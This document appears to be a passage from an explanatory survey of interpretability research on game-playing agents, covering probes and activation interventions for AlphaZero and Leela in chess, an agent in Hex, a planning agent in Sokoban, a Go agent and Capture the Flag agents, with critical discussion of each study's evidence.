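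Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the filter measures what occurs in human games, not what grandmasters know, since a player may understand an idea but rarely get to use it. The same limit applies to the general evidence that M−H exists. In layer 19, activations varied along 8,269 independent directions for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from human games, although the raw inputs had almost equal numbers (728 and 730). The extra variety in AlphaZero's games need not consist of useful concepts. Neither filter tests whether changing AlphaZero's activations changes its moves, so a vector can pass both even if AlphaZero doesn't use it.

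### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in a test of the surviving concepts. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first attempted four puzzles per concept without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

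| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four players improved, but 5 of the 11 additional correct answers came from the first player. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant and report a standard error of 0.12. That error is too small to fit their counts, because changes in whole puzzles that add up to 11 and include two falls have a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that minimum. But if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

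Even if the gain is reliable, the players may not have learned the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster may expect the answer to be a quiet, odd-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that players of this strength look for such moves anyway. The experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, which would have tested this explanation as the control student did for the network. The results show that top players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves from a few examples, but not how much of the improvement is specific to each concept.

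### What the new concepts look like

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to attack a knight, which invited Black to chase the bishop away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of about three points by the usual piece values, and have the better position. If Black had not advanced the pawn, the same sacrifice would have lost.

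Another puzzle for the same concept ends with White sacrificing a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, and described the pawn move as "not natural". Provoking a weakness and sacrificing material are both familiar ideas, but Schut and colleagues concede that the connection between the two puzzles is not obvious. They tentatively describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, which is too broad for a player to know when to apply it.

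Such differences are hard to put into words even when the ideas involved may be ordinary. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models to write short programs that return "true" after a good move and "false" after a weaker one. They tested each program on new positions, including some in which a player had begun with the good move and then lost the advantage. One program, which checked only whether White's queen and Black's queen stood on two particular squares, fitted every example but failed on all of these near misses. Programs by Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 3.1% on average, and 29.6% when the model drew on ideas that had already separated winning from losing positions in a large collection.

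This method doesn't examine the engine's internals, so we can't tell from the low scores whether the missing ideas belong to M−H. The scores do show how easily a contrast between good and bad lines produces an accidental rule. Near misses like those Press and Golubev used would also make a stricter test of AlphaZero's concept vectors.

### How later chess networks learned

Later work on chess uses other networks, mostly transformers. A transformer splits its input into units called tokens and passes information between them at every layer. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these networks, which were trained on very different data.

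| Network | What it learned from |
|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | Self-play with tree search, as in AlphaZero |
| Leela-CF | A fixed collection of Leela's self-play games |
| The 270-million-parameter network in the Chess960 study | The judgements of a stronger engine |
| Maia-3 | Moves by human players on the website Lichess |

Monroe and colleagues found features in Maia-3 for forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and pins (attacks on a piece that cannot safely move away). But Maia-3 is trained to predict human moves, and people make many moves because of forks and pins. Similar features in a Leela network are better evidence that playing the game leads an agent to these concepts, because Leela's training games come from self-play.

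### Six concepts and a shuffled back row

Because its network did not learn from reward, the Chess960 study bears on how well human concepts survive a change in the game, not on what reward teaches. Lomasov and colleagues took ordinary positions from a published set of 1,500 that experts had labelled by theme. They added 240 Chess960 positions that illustrate six concepts, with labels from strong players. Their most accurate probe adapts the method of Schut and colleagues. It gave these results when they trained it on ordinary chess:

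| Concept | Accuracy in ordinary chess | Accuracy in Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

The average drop is about 8 points. Across all three types of probe, the drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 points, which is less than the 10 to 20% in the study's summary. Probes trained only on Chess960 did better than these probes on three concepts and worse on the other three. If the features had merely moved to different directions, retraining the probes should have recovered them, but 240 positions are too few to test this in a network with 1,024 activations per token.

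Lomasov and colleagues also probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network. Logistic regression was 70 to 85% accurate in layers 2 and 5 but only 50 to 65% accurate by layer 15, where its worst results were no better than chance. They conclude that the network represents the game with human-like concepts in its early layers and in an increasingly "alien" way as it gets closer to selecting a move.

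### Tracing a Leela network

Researchers can study what later layers do more directly by breaking their computations into parts. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* for a Leela network with one token for each square of the board. They trained replacement components to imitate each layer using thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then guessed what a feature meant from the squares where it was most active, wrote the guess as an exact rule and checked it.

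In this table, precision is the share of a feature's active squares that fit the rule. Recall is the share of rule-fitting squares on which the feature is active. Layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Rule | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent has a knight here | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| The queens can be exchanged here | 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A pawn can capture a piece here | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
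| The player's queen or rook could give check from here | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| The network's preferred move ends here | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| The network expects to win (active on every square) | 14 | 89.9% | 41.6% |

Lin and colleagues picked features they could interpret, so the list does not show how common such features are. Three chess players also rated the features' consistency from 1 to 5. The features that replaced the network's ordinary neurons averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the neurons.

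To test whether the network uses these features, the researchers changed some of them in a position where White can checkmate in one move. White's queen takes the pawn on h7, where a bishop protects her. Without tree search, the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly less than it gave a pawn capture.

- Blocking the bishop's contribution to three features on h7 lowered the probability of checkmate to 23.4%.
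- Adding a feature for "an enemy rook defends this square" to h7 lowered it to 9.3%.
- Removing the feature for White's own pawn on g2 raised it to 90.6%. Taking the actual pawn off the board had nearly the same effect, raising it to 91.7%.

The first two changes move the probability in the direction a chess player would predict, so in this position the network uses features that match human concepts. The third is strange because the g2 pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate. Lin and colleagues attribute it to too much weight on defence. A network can therefore combine recognisable concepts in a way that no good player would, and miss a win that a club player would see.

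Some features could not be interpreted at all. They may belong to M−H, but Lin and colleagues also suggest more ordinary explanations, such as errors in the replacement components.

### Whether later layers leave human concepts behind

The Leela results suggest another explanation for the falling accuracy in the Chess960 study. Through the layers of the Leela network, the information that affects a move becomes concentrated on the square the piece leaves and the square it goes to. By layer 14, these two squares account for nearly all of the measured influence. A probe for a general property of the board would be less accurate in later layers if it were applied in the wrong place, even if the network had not replaced that property with a concept humans lack.

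Two of the three probes that Lomasov and colleagues used read only the token that the network uses to evaluate its chosen move. Information about the rest of the board could have remained in the other 78 tokens. Their third probe read all the tokens, but it scored only 57 to 67% on ordinary chess, so a further drop would not mean much.

The high scores in early layers are also hard to interpret. The probes read a token that encodes the chosen move, so a probe could recognise "advancing the a, b or c pawns" from the move alone. Without a baseline from the raw input or an untrained network, we cannot tell how much of the early accuracy comes from the network's training. The labels may add to the problem, since a position that experts chose to illustrate one theme can easily contain another.

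Evidence from other networks does not support a general drift either. In AlphaZero, the scores for most known concepts levelled off in later layers, while the score for checkmate threats kept rising. Schut and colleagues found extra variety in AlphaZero's late layers, but they compared only the input and layers 19 to 23, so their figures cannot show a change from early to late layers. The late Leela features in the table above still have plain descriptions, although several concern the choice of move more than the state of the board.

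Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so its skill level can be changed while its weights stay fixed. To measure where the network computes a move, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* switches off its attention heads, the parts that pass information between squares, one at a time. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the average depth of the computation for knight forks 0.88 layers later in the eight-layer network. Two heads in later layers, which link squares mostly by knight moves, came to supply 30% of the total effect. At a higher skill setting, the network therefore relies more on its later layers for a tactic that human players already know. The computation for blunders also moved later, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, so only part of the change is specific to forks. Because Maia-3 learned from human games, a network that learns from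 reward might behave differently.

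## Hex: what AlphaZero represents and what it plays

Probes can find many chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, but they can't show whether the program uses those concepts to choose its moves. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an AlphaZero-style agent that plays the board game Hex and also tested its play in positions that were each built around one concept.

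Hex is played on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty cell, and stones never move or leave the board. Black tries to join the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and White tries to join the left and right edges. The only way to stop the opponent is to complete your own chain, so a game cannot end in a draw. Black moves first and can always win with perfect play. People usually offset this advantage by letting the second player swap colours after the first move, but the agent learned without that rule.

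*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 agents on boards of different sizes, and Lovering and colleagues used the best one for the 9 × 9 board. Like AlphaZero in chess, it learned from wins and losses in self-play, but it searched 64 positions per move. Its network has eight layers of 512 neurons, and every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, so the design doesn't encode which cells touch. As Black, the agent won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that can play perfectly on this board. Black can always win from an empty board, so the agent must have made at least one losing mistake in each game it lost.

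### Bridges, ladder escapes and dead cells

The study tests nine concepts that Hex players use. Four are patterns that connect stones in the middle of the board, one covers connections to an edge, two concern sequences called ladders, and two concern cells where a player should not move. Many of the concepts come from Seymour's strategy guide *Hex*, which labels each cell with a letter for its column and a number for its row. In this notation, the cell d5 touches c5, d4, e4, e5, d6 and c6.

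The simplest concept is the bridge. Seymour's example has white stones on c6 and e5, which do not touch each other but both touch d5 and d6. If Black takes one of those cells, White can connect by taking the other.

Suppose White also has a6 and b6 on the left, and f5, g5, h5 and i5 on the right. Black has all of column d except d5 and d6, plus one stone in a corner, and it is Black's turn.

1. Black plays d5 and now needs only d6 to join the top and bottom edges.
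2. White plays d6, which completes a chain from a6 to i5 and wins the game.

If White plays anywhere else on move 2, Black takes d6 and wins. If Black starts with d6 instead, White must answer with d5.

A ladder is a series of forced moves along an edge. For example, White plays h5, threatening to reach the right edge at i5, so Black has to play there. White continues with h6 and Black answers at i6. If this goes on to the corner, Black's replies form a chain that keeps White from the edge. But if White already has a stone on h8, called a ladder escape, White can play h7 and then reach the edge through either i7 or i8. According to Seymour, the escape has to be in place before the ladder forms, because adding it later gives the opponent time to block.

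A dead cell can no longer affect who wins. If W is the winner once the board is full, a cell is dead when

W(rest of the board, cell black) = W(rest of the board, cell white)

for every possible way of filling the rest of the board. For example, d5 is dead if Black has stones on c5, d4, e4 and e5. A white chain through d5 would have to enter and leave through c6 and d6, but those cells touch each other, so the chain does not need d5. Black doesn't need it either, because the four black stones already connect everything that a stone on d5 could. The related concept of a captured cell involves a pair of empty cells: if the opponent plays in one, the owner can make that stone useless by playing in the other.

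### Probing ordinary and scrambled boards

For each concept, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* uses 2,500 generated boards, some with the concept and some without. Lovering and colleagues ran the network on these boards and trained linear probes on each layer's activations to tell the two groups apart. They repeated this at 21 checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

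They then moved the contents of every cell to another cell, using the same random rearrangement for all the boards. A bridge becomes two stones and two empty cells scattered in fixed but meaningless places. The measure of interest is

selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on scrambled boards

This adapts the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, who randomised the labels instead. A linear probe on the raw board would do equally well in both cases, because the order of the cells doesn't affect its performance. A probe on a network like this one with random weights would also do equally well on average. High selectivity is therefore good evidence that training made the network respond to the actual geometry of Hex.

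The comparison with scrambled boards is weaker evidence that the network represents the exact concept, because scrambling also destroys everything else that depends on geometry, including which player is ahead. If boards with a bridge are won more often than boards without one, a probe might be using the network's estimate of the result.

### Positions that require the concept

Lovering and colleagues also built 100 behavioural tests for each concept. For a concept that helps a player connect, they put the pattern in a random place, joined both players' stones to their edges, and added other stones to make a legal position. The opponent then attacks the pattern. The agent wins if it makes the expected replies and loses otherwise, as in the bridge position above.

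Such positions rarely resemble the agent's own games, so success on them is some evidence that its skill extends beyond familiar boards. It is weaker evidence about the network, because the agent chooses its moves with tree search. In the bridge position, White's correct move wins at once, so a search that tries it will find the win even if the network has no feature for bridges. Lovering and colleagues therefore also scored the network's move preferences without search.

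Dead and captured cells need a different kind of test because there is no single correct reply. The agent plays both sides from a given position and passes if it never fills the cell.

### The order of learning

The trained network encoded most of the concepts with high selectivity. The exceptions were ladder escapes and bottlenecks (formations that often lead to ladders), which probes could detect almost as well on scrambled boards. This may be because both occur only near the edges and have few possible arrangements. A probe can learn these few arrangements cell by cell, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the network encodes the concept.

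The agent began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through training. Probe accuracy rose later, and the two measures converged near the end. The agent with search also improved on the behavioural tests before the network alone did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a concept first and the network learns it later, as it trains to match the search's choices.

Earlier work on the same board size shows that a network can learn the results of search in this way. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a network to imitate a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Without searching, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from.

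Comparing the search with the network gives better evidence for this order, because both are tested on the same positions. Comparing behaviour with probe accuracy is less reliable, because a linear probe can miss a feature in its early, less orderly form, and a small improvement in the network may be enough for the search to find a winning move. A looser measure supports this caution, since the correct move's score stood out from the average in many tests before the agent could pass them reliably. Lovering and colleagues take this as a sign of "pre-conceptual" information.

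The concepts may have appeared much earlier in training than "halfway" suggests, because Jones saved the checkpoints at exponentially increasing amounts of computation. If each checkpoint had used twice as much as the one before, the 11th of 21 would come after only 0.1% of the total. The spacing does not affect the order of events.

The network also had to learn which cells are neighbours. Lovering and colleagues compared the first layer's weights for different cells and found that the most similar pairs nearly matched the true neighbours about three quarters of the way through the checkpoints. This match began to improve only after the agent's play did. So the agent did not first learn the board's layout and then build concepts on it, at least not in a form this comparison can detect.

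### Middle and late layers

Lovering and colleagues call a concept short-term if using it is enough to win the game, and long-term otherwise. The bridge in the position above is short-term because the stones on each side already reach White's edges. If those stones stopped in the middle of the board, the same bridge would be long-term.

Probes detected short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term ones best in the middle layers. In chess, threatened checkmates were also clearest in the last layers. This may be because the last layers produce the move and the estimate of the result, and a connection that wins immediately affects both. A late-layer probe for a short-term bridge may therefore be detecting that a win is available, not what kind of pattern provides it.

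A later study, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), found related patterns in a different network on a 19 × 19 board. It examined attention maps, which show how strongly a network draws on each cell when it combines information. One map highlighted the black stones that a winning connection needed but not irrelevant ones. Another highlighted cells through which a player could connect even if the opponent moved first. These are selected examples without a control baseline, so they illustrate what such a network can detect but don't show how consistently it does so.

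### Why a win-or-lose reward neglects dead cells

The network encoded dead cells less well, and the agent also played less reliably with them. By the end of training, the agent still failed about 25% of the behavioural tests for dead and captured cells.

Recognizing dead cells helps people because it leaves them fewer moves to consider. Seymour advises never playing in one, since it wastes a turn. MoHex has this knowledge built in. Anthony and colleagues describe a hand-made theorem prover that removes provably inferior moves from its search.

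Filling a dead cell has the same effect as passing, which changes the result in some positions but not others. If the next useful move decides the game, passing turns a win into a loss. But if bridges already connect White's stones to both edges, White can pass and still win by answering each of Black's attacks, so the position's value stays at 1. In a lost position, every move is worth −1 against correct play. The reward therefore distinguishes a dead cell from a useful one only while the result is still at stake. Even then, the search can select the useful move because it leads to a win, without the network having a feature for dead cells.

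When several moves all win, their values barely differ, so the search tends to follow the network's existing move probabilities. The network then trains to match the search, so the agent can keep filling dead cells. In one game that Lovering and colleagues analysed by hand, the agent gave a higher probability to a move that prolonged the game than to one that won immediately. It valued both above 0.98, equivalent to a winning chance of over 99%.

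A reward that favoured quick wins would remove the tie. A discount of 0.99 per move, for example, would always make the quicker win worth slightly more. A win on the next move would be worth 0.99, while a win delayed by one wasted turn and the opponent's reply would be worth about 0.97.

Programs for other games show the same indifference. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) notes that AlphaZero-type agents often make wasteful moves once they evaluate a position as won, and occasionally lose as a result. In Go, *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) attributes weak endgame moves to a reward that counts only wins, and describes how KataGo adds the expected score to its objective. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, describes a chess position where AlphaZero forced a draw. According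 to a grandmaster, other moves also drew but gave the opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero's training gave it no incentive to choose those moves instead.

These cases suggest that reward tends to leave out concepts about winning efficiently or exploiting a fallible opponent. People care about these partly because they have goals beyond the result of a game between perfect players.

### Other explanations for the failures

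The 25% failure rate is not directly comparable with results for the other concepts, because a forced position tests particular replies, whereas the agent can fail a dead-cell test on any move until the game ends. If the agent had a 2% chance of filling the cell on each of 15 moves, it would fail about 26% of the tests (1 − 0.98¹⁵). Some failures may not be mistakes, since, as Seymour points out, a player who has already secured a connection sometimes has to fill captured cells to complete the chain.

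Dead cells may also be harder to recognise, in which case a network of this size could encode them poorly under any reward. Researchers could test this by training the same agent with a small bonus for short games. If it then filled fewer dead cells and probes detected them better, the original reward would be the likely cause of the poor encoding. Lovering and colleagues studied an agent with a single reward, so they could not make this comparison.

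They also did not intervene on the activations. Their results show that the network encodes bridges and that the agent defends them, but the defence could come from the search or some other feature. A direct test would be to erase the bridge feature and see whether White still answers d5 with d6. Researchers have run similar tests on an agent's planning features in the puzzle game Sokoban.

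## Sokoban: changing an agent's features to change its plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and found features that predict where it will walk and where it will push boxes. They then changed those features and checked whether the agent took a different route, which is the kind of test that was missing for Hex.

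### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if the square behind it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent receives these rewards:

- −0.01 for every step
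- +1 for pushing a box onto a target
- −1 for pushing a box off a target
- +10 for getting all four boxes onto targets

Rewards come more often than in chess or Hex, but taking an early one can be a mistake. If a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, pushing it onto the target earns 1 immediately but may block the agent from reaching another box inside. Finishing the level is worth much more, since a final reward of 10 that is 30 steps away is still worth about 4 at the agent's discount of 0.97 per step. An agent has to consider the distant effects of each push to earn that reward reliably.

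Unlike AlphaZero, the Sokoban agent has no built-in search and no simulator of the game. Its network, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. A layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the neighbouring squares, along with a summary of the whole board. All three layers run three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each run a tick. The numbers carry over from one move to the next, so they serve as the agent's memory. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

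### Variables of the agent's future

Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts at each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and "never", meaning not again in this episode. Suppose a target lies two squares to the right of a box, and the agent is about to push the box onto it. The box push direction is "right" for the box's square and for the empty square beside it, and "never" for the target. After the first push, the value for the box's original square becomes "never", unless the agent will later push another box through it.

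These two concepts cannot be worked out from the board alone, unlike material in chess or bridges in Hex. Another player might push the same box to a different target, which would give the same squares different values. The researchers therefore had to let the agent finish each episode and then label the earlier boards. The labels are still well defined because the board and the agent's memory and weights determine its future moves. The game involves no chance, and the trained agent always takes its highest-rated action.

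An agent's activations must contain its next move in some form, since the network is about to produce it, but they don't have to contain the route of a box the agent won't touch for another 30 steps. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another agent of the same design and could predict more than 90% of its box movements 50 steps in advance.

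### Probe scores by layer

For each layer, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the concept's value at a square from only the 32 numbers at that square. They also trained probes on a 3 × 3 block of squares. The baseline probes used the same squares of the raw board, which shows only whether each square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent.

Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could be very accurate by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and averaged it over the five values. A probe that always predicts "never" would score at most 0.2.

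| Concept | Squares read | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent approach direction | 3 × 3 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box push direction | 3 × 3 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Probes can decode both concepts from every layer. Reading the neighbouring squares helped the baseline far more than it helped the probes on activations, which suggests that the network stores most of its information about a square at that square's position.

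The baseline is weak, however, because a single square of the raw board contains no information about the rest of the level, while the activations at that square include information from the whole board. Even an untrained network's activations would include some of this information. Scores rose over the first 50 million training steps, which suggests that training produced much of the result. But the labels come from the agent's own behaviour, which may simply be harder to predict early in training.

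Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent represents its plan as a list of future actions. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes but did only slightly better than their baseline. So the agent's plan is easier to decode as a map of what will happen at each square than as a sequence of moves. If two planned paths cross, the map does not show which one the agent will take first.

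### Reading the plan as it changes

Drawing the probe's prediction for each square as an arrow produces a picture of the plan. The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, although some are missing or wrong.

In one level, the arrows after the first tick led the upper-left box down into a corridor and along it to the central target. This is the shortest route, but it cannot work because the box in the corridor would block the agent from reaching the side of the box it would need to push, as well as another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the agent changed its plan without trying this route on the board. The arrows in the corridor disappeared, and arrows along a longer route around it replaced them.

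To see whether extra computation improves the plan, the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 more ticks. The decoded plan became better at predicting what the agent later did. The researchers also built levels with the misleading corridor entrance described above. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor was two squares long, and three when it was 14 squares long. In the longest corridors, the arrows extended backward from the box at the far end. When they reached the entrance, the plan changed from pushing the nearby box onto its target to moving it out of the way.

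The features also worked in some levels unlike those in training. The arrows still connected boxes to targets when there were five or six boxes, and when the agent was missing from the board. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows moved to a new route in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in only three of five. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the plan adapts.

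### Adding a direction to a square

Each probe has a vector of 32 weights, w_k, for each value k of its concept. To make the agent represent a square as having that value, Bush and colleagues added the vector to the square's activations g:

g′ = g + w_k

They designed two kinds of level, each with a short route that the agent normally takes and a longer one that also works. In the first kind, the agent can walk either route to reach the boxes. In the second, three boxes are next to their targets and the agent can push the fourth along either route.

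At every step of the intervention, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector to the square at the start of the long route, until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They used agent-approach vectors for walking routes and box-push vectors for box routes. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

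For each kind of level, they used 25 designs and made eight versions of each by rotation and reflection, for a total of 200. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size to the same squares. These are the average success rates over five sets of vectors:

| Layer changed | Walking route: probe vectors | Walking route: random vectors | Box route: probe vectors | Box route: random vectors |
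|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked better than random vectors in every layer. But random vectors also succeeded in about 30% of cases in five of the six comparisons, and their success varied greatly from one set to another. Random vectors may succeed because any large change along the short route can disrupt the agent's plan to use it. Such disruption explains the result for box routes in layer 3 least well, since random changes there almost never produced the long route.

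Leaving out the "never" vectors lowered the success rate, much more for walking routes than for box routes. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent's choice of path depends more on the squares it represents as ones to avoid.

### Why this is stronger evidence than a probe

A probe's score is only a correlation, but these experiments changed the activations while keeping the board the same, and the agent usually acted in line with the label on the added vector. The effect also spread beyond the edited squares. The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, but in their examples the decoded plan soon included the rest, and the agent then followed that plan. Later computation must therefore be using the edited features.

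The same method could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without extra thinking steps. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the nearby box aside, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. This improvement is harder to attribute to general disruption, although the box vector worked no better than a random one in layer 2.

These interventions show that the features can change the plan. They don't show that the agent needs them, because the researchers did not erase the features and test whether it could still plan. The levels were also simple, with an obvious alternative route. Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult standard levels and a more precise edit, which set the probe's output to a chosen value. They measured how often the box or the agent then moved in the chosen direction:

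| Concept | Probe's F1 score | Average success | Success with the best of three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

In the last column, a case is a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, because some directions would have left a box stuck. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

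The agent's direction was fairly easy to decode, but changing it had little effect on these levels. This seems to conflict with the success rates of 90% or more for walking routes. A likely explanation is that the walking levels left the agent free to choose its path, while in ordinary levels the plan for the boxes determines much of the path.

### Finding the plan in single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced these results to individual channels that store the plan in the network from the 2024 study. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer keeps for every square. A typical plan channel is high wherever the agent will push a box to the right. The probes had given weight to these channels, but also to others that were only correlated with the plan. Editing the channels directly raised the best-direction success rate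 from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes and from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's own movement.

They also tested whether the agent needs this information by clearing what selected channels had stored from the previous step. Clearing the 59 channels that hold parts of the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The groups differ in size, but clearing a random 37 of the plan channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

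The plan grows through connections between channels, which extend a route forward from a box and backward from a target, one square at a time. Negative values spread back from walls and erase routes leading into them. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The agent usually prefers short routes, as a person would, but the researchers found no sign that the channels record a route's length. A shorter route tends to win because its two ends meet sooner.

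This casts some doubt on whether the agent compares plans by how good their outcomes would be, which many definitions of planning require. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a feature that gave the value of each plan and didn't find one, though they had low confidence that it was absent. By 2025, they considered the channel activations themselves similar to such values.

The network's layout mirrors the board, which made all of this easier to find. Bush and colleagues got similar probe and intervention results for a more standard network without memory, but that network also kept a separate set of activations for each square. In a network without that structure, researchers would have to find where a plan is stored before editing it.

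### Frequent features and important ones

Removing features can also show which ones matter most. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, did this for an agent that plays Go on a 7 × 7 board against the program GnuGo. Pravetz recorded the network's activations during games and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into 64 groups of similar states. These groups are the study's "concepts", rather than ideas that Go players named in advance. A second network then learned to choose moves from the group number alone.

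Pravetz removed a group by replacing the agent's move with a random legal one in every position that belonged to that group. The full agent won every game. The most common group covered 33.0% of positions, and removing it lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points. Another group covered only 15.4%, but removing it lowered the win rate by 48.2 points, to 51.8%. Relative to the share of positions covered, the second drop was about 11 times as large. How often a feature is active is a poor guide to its importance. A random move may do little harm in a common type of position if many moves are good enough, but lose the game in a rarer type.

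Unlike the Sokoban interventions, Pravetz's test removes the agent's whole decision in certain positions, so it measures how much good play matters there, not whether the agent uses a particular piece of information. Pravetz also switched positions to other groups and found that the chosen move changed in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. Some moves were bound to change, because the second network had no other information about the board.

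The exact figures may not carry over to other agents or opponents. Repeating the clustering from different random starting points gave substantially different groups. GnuGo is also a weak test on such a small board, since one agent won 98% of its games even though its network put every position in the same group.

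## Capture the Flag: learning game variables from a win-or-loss signal

In the board and puzzle games discussed so far, the agent's input covered the whole board. A player in a first-person video game sees only what is in front of it and has to remember or infer the rest, such as who has taken the flag. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepMind agents that learned such a game from the images on the screen, and tests which facts about the match a linear probe could read from the agents' activations.

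### The game

The agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. Each of the two teams, usually made up of two players, has a base with a flag. A player scores a capture by touching the flag in the opponents' base, carrying it home and touching its own team's flag, which must be in its place. Players can tag opponents, which sends them back to their base after a delay. A tagged flag carrier drops the flag, leaving it "stray". A player from the team that owns the stray flag can return it by touching it, and an opponent can pick it up and carry on. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

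A team can't score while its own flag is missing, so good players keep track of where both flags are and who has them. The screen shows each flag's status.

Fifteen times a second, the agent receives an 84 × 84 colour image and chooses one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging, so a five-minute match takes 4,500 steps. The map changes from match to match, so memorising one layout does not help.

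The obvious reward, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, comes much too late. The agents discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward loses half its value every 69 steps, or 4.6 seconds. A win is worth about 0.0001 one minute before the end and about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ at the start of the match. AlphaZero could learn from a late result because it did not discount rewards and because tree search gave it a training target for every move. The Capture the Flag agents could not use tree search because they had no simulator.

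### Two levels of training

The game awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag. Each agent has its own table of 13 weights, w, which converts an event at step t, written ρ_t, into a reward w(ρ_t). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the agent's policy π to maximise its expected discounted reward:

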